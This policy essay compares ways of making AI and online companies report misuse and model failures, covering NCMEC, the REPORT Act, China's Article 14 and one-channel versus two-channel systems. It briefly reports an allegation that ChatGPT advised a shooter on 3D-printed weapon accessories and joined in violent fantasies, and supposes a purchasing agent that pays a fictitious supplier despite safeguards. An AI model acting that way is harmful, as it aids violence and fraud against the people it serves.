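American online companies must already report some of their users. If they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services, they must report it to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. The law punishes companies for knowingly failing to report but does not require them to search for the material.

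The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. In April 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford published *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, based on interviews with platforms, NCMEC and police. Officers said they could not keep up with the reports or tell which to investigate first. A report that would lead to a person who was abusing a child could look the same as one that would lead to nobody. Many companies left out basic facts about the uploader, and some reports concerned memes that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. If nobody at the company had looked at a file, the police might also need a warrant to open it.

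The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, now requires companies to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, adds child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to what they must report, and raises the fines. Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had let companies combine reports about the same viral image. Those reports still covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so the drop in reports exaggerates the improvement.

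AI companies now send reports too. OpenAI sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the same months of 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, says Anthropic publishes a count of its reports to NCMEC. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train AI. Amazon did not say where the material came from, so NCMEC could do little with the reports.

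A duty to report threats of violence would probably work less well than a duty to report child abuse material. Software can recognise much child abuse material by comparing it with a list of known images, and possessing it is a crime whatever the user intended. No such list exists for threats, and a violent message may be lawful. Amazon's reports suggest that any such duty should at least require enough detail for the recipient to act.

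### China's broader duty

China already requires AI services to report misuse in general. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Article 14 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other bodies.

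The institute describes this as a system for controlling information rather than for catching catastrophic failures. A duty to report unlawful use covers whatever the law forbids, and Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech. A user could be reported to the authorities for asking a question that would be legal in Canada. Lawmakers elsewhere who want a duty to report misuse should therefore name the crimes it covers.

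Article 14 also puts a model's bad output and a user's bad conduct under one duty. Other countries would have to decide whether to do the same.

### One channel or two

| | Report about a user | Report about a model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Hours or less, if someone is in danger | Usually days |
| Best recipient | Police | The developer and a technical body |
| Private information | The user's name and conversations, which the police need | Names are seldom needed |
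| Risk to the company | The user may sue; victims may sue if it stays silent | It may be admitting its own fault |

These differences favour separate systems, but one event can require a report to each. According to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026), a Mother Jones article alleged in November 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, and had joined in graphic violent fantasies. If the allegation is true, the police needed to know about the user, and whoever checks ChatGPT's safeguards needed to know about its answers. A report that described only the shooter's messages would have omitted those answers, which were the part that embarrassed the company.

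A deployer could face a smaller version of this. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer tells the purchasing agent to pay a supplier that does not exist, and the agent pays even though its safeguards should have stopped it. The manufacturer will probably call it fraud, dismiss the employee and perhaps tell the police. The developer may never learn that the safeguards failed, and they could fail again at other firms.

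Supporters of a single form with two routes would begin their argument with this case. The manufacturer may not know at first which kind of event it had, and with a single form it would not have to decide. It would state whether anyone was in danger, what the person did and what the AI system did. Software would send the first two answers to the police and the third, without names, to a technical body. Both reports would carry the same reference number so that investigators could match them later. A small company that reports once in several years is also more likely to find one address than two.

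In an emergency, the company should telephone the police rather than file a form. A single intake system would attract attackers because it would hold names, private conversations and descriptions of security weaknesses in one place. The CyberTipline receives tens of thousands of reports a day, while the AI Incident Database gains about one a day, so reports of model failures could easily be overlooked in a shared queue.

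Companies' trust may matter most. A technical body can promise not to use a near-miss report against the company that files it, but companies will find that harder to believe if the form also goes to the police. NASA's aviation reporting system shows that a mixed intake can work. It passes reports of crimes to prosecutors, and pilots accept this because the exceptions to its confidentiality are few and they know them in advance. If an AI reporting system also took reports of misuse, the reports that fall under exceptions could outnumber all the others.

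Separate systems are therefore the better default, provided that the law deals with the overlap. The law could require a company that reports a user to the police to say within a few days whether the AI system gave help that its safeguards should have blocked. If it did, the company would send the technical body a second notice describing the request and the response, without identifying the user. This would take little extra work, because the reviewer has already read the conversation. It would also stop a company from blaming an incident entirely on the user when its own safeguard had failed.

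Companies can share patterns of misuse without naming ordinary users. The Future of Life Institute lists eight reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025 on groups that misused its models. The reports describe methods such as phishing and give the number of accounts OpenAI banned. Reports like these can help other developers recognise the same methods, but they come out too late to stop an attack and contain only what the company chooses to disclose.
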